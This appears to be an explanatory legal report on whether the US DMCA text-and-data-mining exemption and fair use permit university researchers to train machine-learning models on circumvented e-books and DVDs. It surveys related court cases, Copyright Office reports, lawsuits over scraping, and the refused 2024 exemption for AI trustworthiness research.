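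The Register still has to make the formal recommendation, and the Librarian has to adopt it. On 8 June 2026, the House passed H.R. 6028, which would move that final decision from the Librarian to the Register (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*). As of July, the latest action listed on Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 6028* was the bill's arrival in the Senate.

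## Does the exemption cover training machine-learning models?

The exemption covers training a model if university researchers train it for their own scholarship and meet the rule's other conditions. The clearest statement of this so far is one sentence in the Copyright Office's renewal notice of 28 October 2026. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the Office wrote in reply to AAP that "circumventing TPMs to compile AI model training data sets" is "permitted by the exemption".

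The Office added that AAP itself acknowledged this, so publishers and the Office seem to agree on what the current rule allows. Gayed, however, thought publishers had wanted to "fence off" this use.

The sentence covers only compiling a data set, which means breaking digital locks and assembling the files. It does not address what researchers may do with the finished model. It is also only the Office's interpretation of a rule whose wording is not changing, and a judge could interpret that wording differently.

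### Using a model and training one

The Office had been more cautious in 2024. The petitioners gave it many examples of machine learning in TDM research and asked it not to rule out generative AI (models that produce new text, images or video) as a research tool. In November, Authors Alliance reported that the Office had agreed that scholars could use a wide range of tools, including AI, as long as the purpose was scholarly TDM research and teaching. The Office did not address whether scholars could compile data, or reuse an existing corpus, to train generative models.

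A scholar who asks an existing model to label the speaker of every line in 2,000 novels is using AI as a tool. She might instead label a few hundred pages herself and train a new model to label the rest. This second project trains on the corpus, but it is still ordinary text and data mining, and like the first, it produces nothing that resembles a novel.

It is harder to say whether the exemption covers generative models, partly because they can also be research tools. In a white paper on scholarly content and AI, MIT (2026) gives the example of a model trained on recipes for making materials, which researchers had extracted from published papers. The model can generate results for materials that were not in its training data, but its purpose is to study materials.

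The Office's 2026 sentence refers to AI models without excluding generative ones, so it fills much of the gap left in 2024, but the condition about purpose still applies. A literary historian who trains a small generative model on novels from the 1950s to study their style has a good case. The case is weaker for a computer scientist who uses the same novels to improve a general-purpose chatbot's prose. Her work may be scholarship, but she is training on the novels without studying them, and the rule does not define TDM precisely enough to settle whether that counts as TDM.

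Authors Alliance noted that laws permitting TDM in the European Union, Singapore and Japan also allow a broad range of other uses, including training generative models. American scholars have to rely on a temporary rule, one sentence of interpretation and fair use.

### A team with 2,000 e-books and 300 DVDs

Suppose a university team wants to study how dialogue has changed in fiction and film. It plans to use 2,000 e-books and 300 DVDs that the university bought to train a model that can classify and generate dialogue.

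The exemption allows the team to decrypt the e-books, although the store's terms may still forbid it. The team's purpose when it decrypts them matters because the exemption covers circumvention only for scholarly TDM research and teaching. If the team already intends to sell the model, also publishing a paper about it would probably not be enough to qualify.

The rule has no separate provision on training. Once the team has removed the digital locks, Section 1201 has little bearing on the copies made in training, and the main question is whether those copies are fair use. But the team must still keep the corpus secure, and large models often need more computing power than a campus has. The rule does not mention rented cloud servers. A university relying on its own security standard would have to ask whether it would put its own highly confidential information on such servers. The same question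 arises if the team sends passages to a commercial chatbot for labelling, since the passages then leave the university.

The researchers may open the books and films to check whether the model has learned to recognise sarcasm or is just copying a scene. The 2024 viewing provision covers this because it is part of the research. The provision does not deal with text that the model produces. If the model can recite a whole chapter, letting people read it that way would undermine the limit on viewing, but nothing in the rule directly addresses that case.

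A scholar at one nonprofit university may log in to another's corpus and train her own model on it for a separate TDM project. The host university may not send her the books or films, so she has to train the model on its systems. It is less clear whether she may download the trained model, because the rule restricts downloading the works but does not mention weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up most of a model.

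Releasing the weights is the biggest uncertainty for a team that wants others to be able to check its results. In a May 2025 report on generative AI training, the Copyright Office concluded that weights can contain copies of works that a model has memorised. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* explains the reasoning that a compressed file can be a copy even though nobody can read it directly, as long as a machine can recover the content. On that view, publishing the weights could disseminate part of the corpus.

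The team could reduce the risk by testing for memorisation first, for example by giving the model the opening lines of each book and checking how much of the text that follows it reproduces word for word. It could also release only the classifier, which outputs labels and has less need to retain whole sentences. But the rule has no threshold below which memorised text is harmless, so a good test result would support the team's case without guaranteeing it.

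When researchers work with a company, the company's staff may not break digital locks under this exemption or have access to the corpus. The rule does not forbid corporate funding, and in 2021 the Register declined to add an express ban on commercial use. It therefore seems acceptable for a company to fund a study whose results everyone can read. If a contract gives the company the model for use in a product, the team would find it hard to argue that it broke the locks solely for scholarship.

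The harder case is a company that downloads the model's weights two years after the team released them publicly. The team broke the digital locks on the books for a scholarly purpose, and the company did not break any. The rule does not address later uses of a model. The company would still need a defence to copyright infringement if the weights contained copies of the books.

### Whether the training is fair use

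The exemption removes only liability under Section 1201, so the owner of any of the 2,300 works could still sue the team for infringement. The Register has found that scholarly text and data mining is likely to be fair use, but courts do not have to follow her. Her reasoning also began with research that produced statistics about books. Most lawsuits over model training involve companies.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the AI company Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup held that training the company's language models on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a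 printed copy the company had paid for, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim, mainly because the plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books. He still thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works even if it never copies a sentence. In testing, Llama had reproduced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

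The university team has a strong fair use argument under *Bartz* because it paid for its books. It would probably have one under *Kadrey* too if it kept the model for research, since a model that nobody outside the project uses cannot flood the market with novels. Releasing a model that writes publishable fiction would weaken the *Kadrey* argument. Neither judge had to decide whether breaking a digital lock to get the text affects fair use.

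The Copyright Office's 2025 report was less favourable to AI developers than *Bartz*. In the report, the third in a series on copyright and AI, the Office traced the copying through the stages of training and deployment, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). The Office thought assembling a data set and copying works for training generally infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*.

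The Office also rejected two of the industry's main arguments, as The Decoder's *US Copyright Office says fair use does not cover AI* reported. One compares training to a person learning from books. The other holds that training is "non-expressive", meaning that a model extracts only statistical patterns and doesn't use the author's creative expression. The second argument is close to the usual defence of TDM, so its rejection might worry scholars, although the Office was writing about models that generate expression themselves. It thought non-commercial research was likely to be fair if the outputs could not reproduce portions of the works. At the other extreme, it thought fair use was unlikely to cover copying from pirate sources to produce competing material when licences were reasonably available.

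The university team is much closer to the first case, and would be even closer if it released only the classifier. But the report is not binding. The Office issued it as a "pre-publication version" just before the Trump administration fired Shira Perlmutter, the Register.

Training a model can fall outside fair use even if the model is not generative. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross could not rely on fair use when it copied legal summaries to train a competing search tool. The tool found existing court opinions and did not write new text. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Authors Alliance says it argued on appeal that upholding the ruling would make it harder for researchers to create new tools. Ross, unlike a scholar, wanted to compete with the company whose summaries it had copied, which is an important difference. But a broad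 appeals ruling could still affect academic models that classify or search texts.

#### Licences for training

The availability of licences could also change the team's legal position. In its 2025 report, the Office thought unlicensed training was less likely to be fair where licences were available to meet developers' needs. For TDM, the Register repeated in 2024 her earlier view that lost licence fees count only if the new use substitutes for the original, but she also gave considerable weight to the lack of a workable licensing market. Authors Alliance worried that lawful research could become unlawful once publishers offer suitable licences.

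For now there is little sign of such licences for the books and films scholars want. In their August 2026 renewal petition, Authors Alliance and the Library Copyright Alliance acknowledged that fair use law "continues to evolve" but argued that no new development undermined the exemption. They also said that commercial TDM products did not include the full range of texts researchers needed. The petition does not mention AI training. In October the Register acknowledged the limitations of licences, according to the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026), one of the two members of the Library Copyright Alliance.

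ARL reported that library groups had joined a brief defending fair use in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, one of the first AI copyright cases to reach summary judgment. The *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* decisions are binding in New York, where the case is being heard, so a ruling may show how far those precedents extend to generative models.

In 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Doe v. GitHub*, in which programmers sued over a coding assistant trained on public software. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomed the decision under a headline saying that the court "saves AI Training". CCIA is a technology trade group that had filed a brief in the case. The dispute concerned Section 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids removing information such as an author's name or licence terms, so the decision offers little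 guidance on fair use or digital locks.

### Lawsuits over scraping

Companies that train models cannot use the TDM exemption, and some copyright owners have begun to sue them under Section 1201 instead of arguing about fair use. Many of these cases concern YouTube. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) describes a suit alleging that Runway, which makes AI video tools, bypassed YouTube's protections against downloading. The complaint contains only the Section 1201 claim. Another group of YouTube creators dropped a similar class action against Meta that month.

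Creators accuse Apple of scraping millions of videos, and statutory damages for one million acts of circumvention would start at $200 million. Apple replied that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Its objection is probably based on the difference between access and copying. Section 1201 forbids anyone to bypass a control on access, but for controls on copying it forbids only trafficking in tools that bypass them. Anyone can watch most YouTube videos, so a measure that stops people from saving them might control only copying.

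These cases matter to academic researchers because the TDM exemption does not cover streaming. If the university team bypassed YouTube's protections to add 10,000 videos to its 300 DVDs, the exemption would not protect it, just as it does not protect Runway.

Two other suits test whether barriers to automated visitors count as TPMs. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells automated access to search results, along with the AI search company Perplexity and others. It claimed that SerpApi violated Section 1201 by scraping Reddit posts from Google's results. Google then sued SerpApi over SearchGuard, a system that sends each unfamiliar visitor's browser a small test that automated software usually fails.

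A judge dismissed Google's complaint in July 2026 but allowed the company to file a new version. Techdirt reported two main problems with the complaint. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and some search results contain none. Other results included copyrighted material, such as licensed images, but it often belonged to other people, and Google had not alleged that it set up SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority.

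Reddit may face the same difficulty, since its users own the copyright in their posts. But its case is in a different court, which as of July had not ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. YouTube creators are in a better position on this point because they generally own the videos they are suing over.

### The AI research exemption that the Office refused

The Register had already considered similar barriers in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption to study AI systems themselves. They wanted to bypass restrictions on generative models to test whether the models were trustworthy, for example whether their answers were biased, and to share what they found. The existing exemption for good-faith security research may not cover this work, because a biased answer is not necessarily a security flaw.

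The researchers pointed to account requirements, limits on the number of queries and safeguards that block some responses. The Register concluded that most of these obstacles did not come from TPMs that someone could circumvent. Authors Alliance explained that they came from the way companies provide the models. The model runs on the company's servers, and users send it questions without receiving a copy of the software. An exemption from Section 1201 cannot require the company to reopen a researcher's closed account.

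The Librarian refused the exemption but agreed with the Register that research on AI security and trustworthiness deserved attention from Congress and regulators. In the final rule, the Librarian described Section 1201 as "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technology.

Authors Alliance thought the decision could also help scholars who want to mine streaming services or social media. If an account requirement or a limit on queries is not a TPM, a researcher who gets around it does not violate Section 1201 and so needs no exemption. But the Register was considering AI platforms, and Reddit and Google have asked courts to treat barriers against scraping as TPMs. A scholar who relies on the Register's reasoning takes a risk until those courts rule, and could still lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract.
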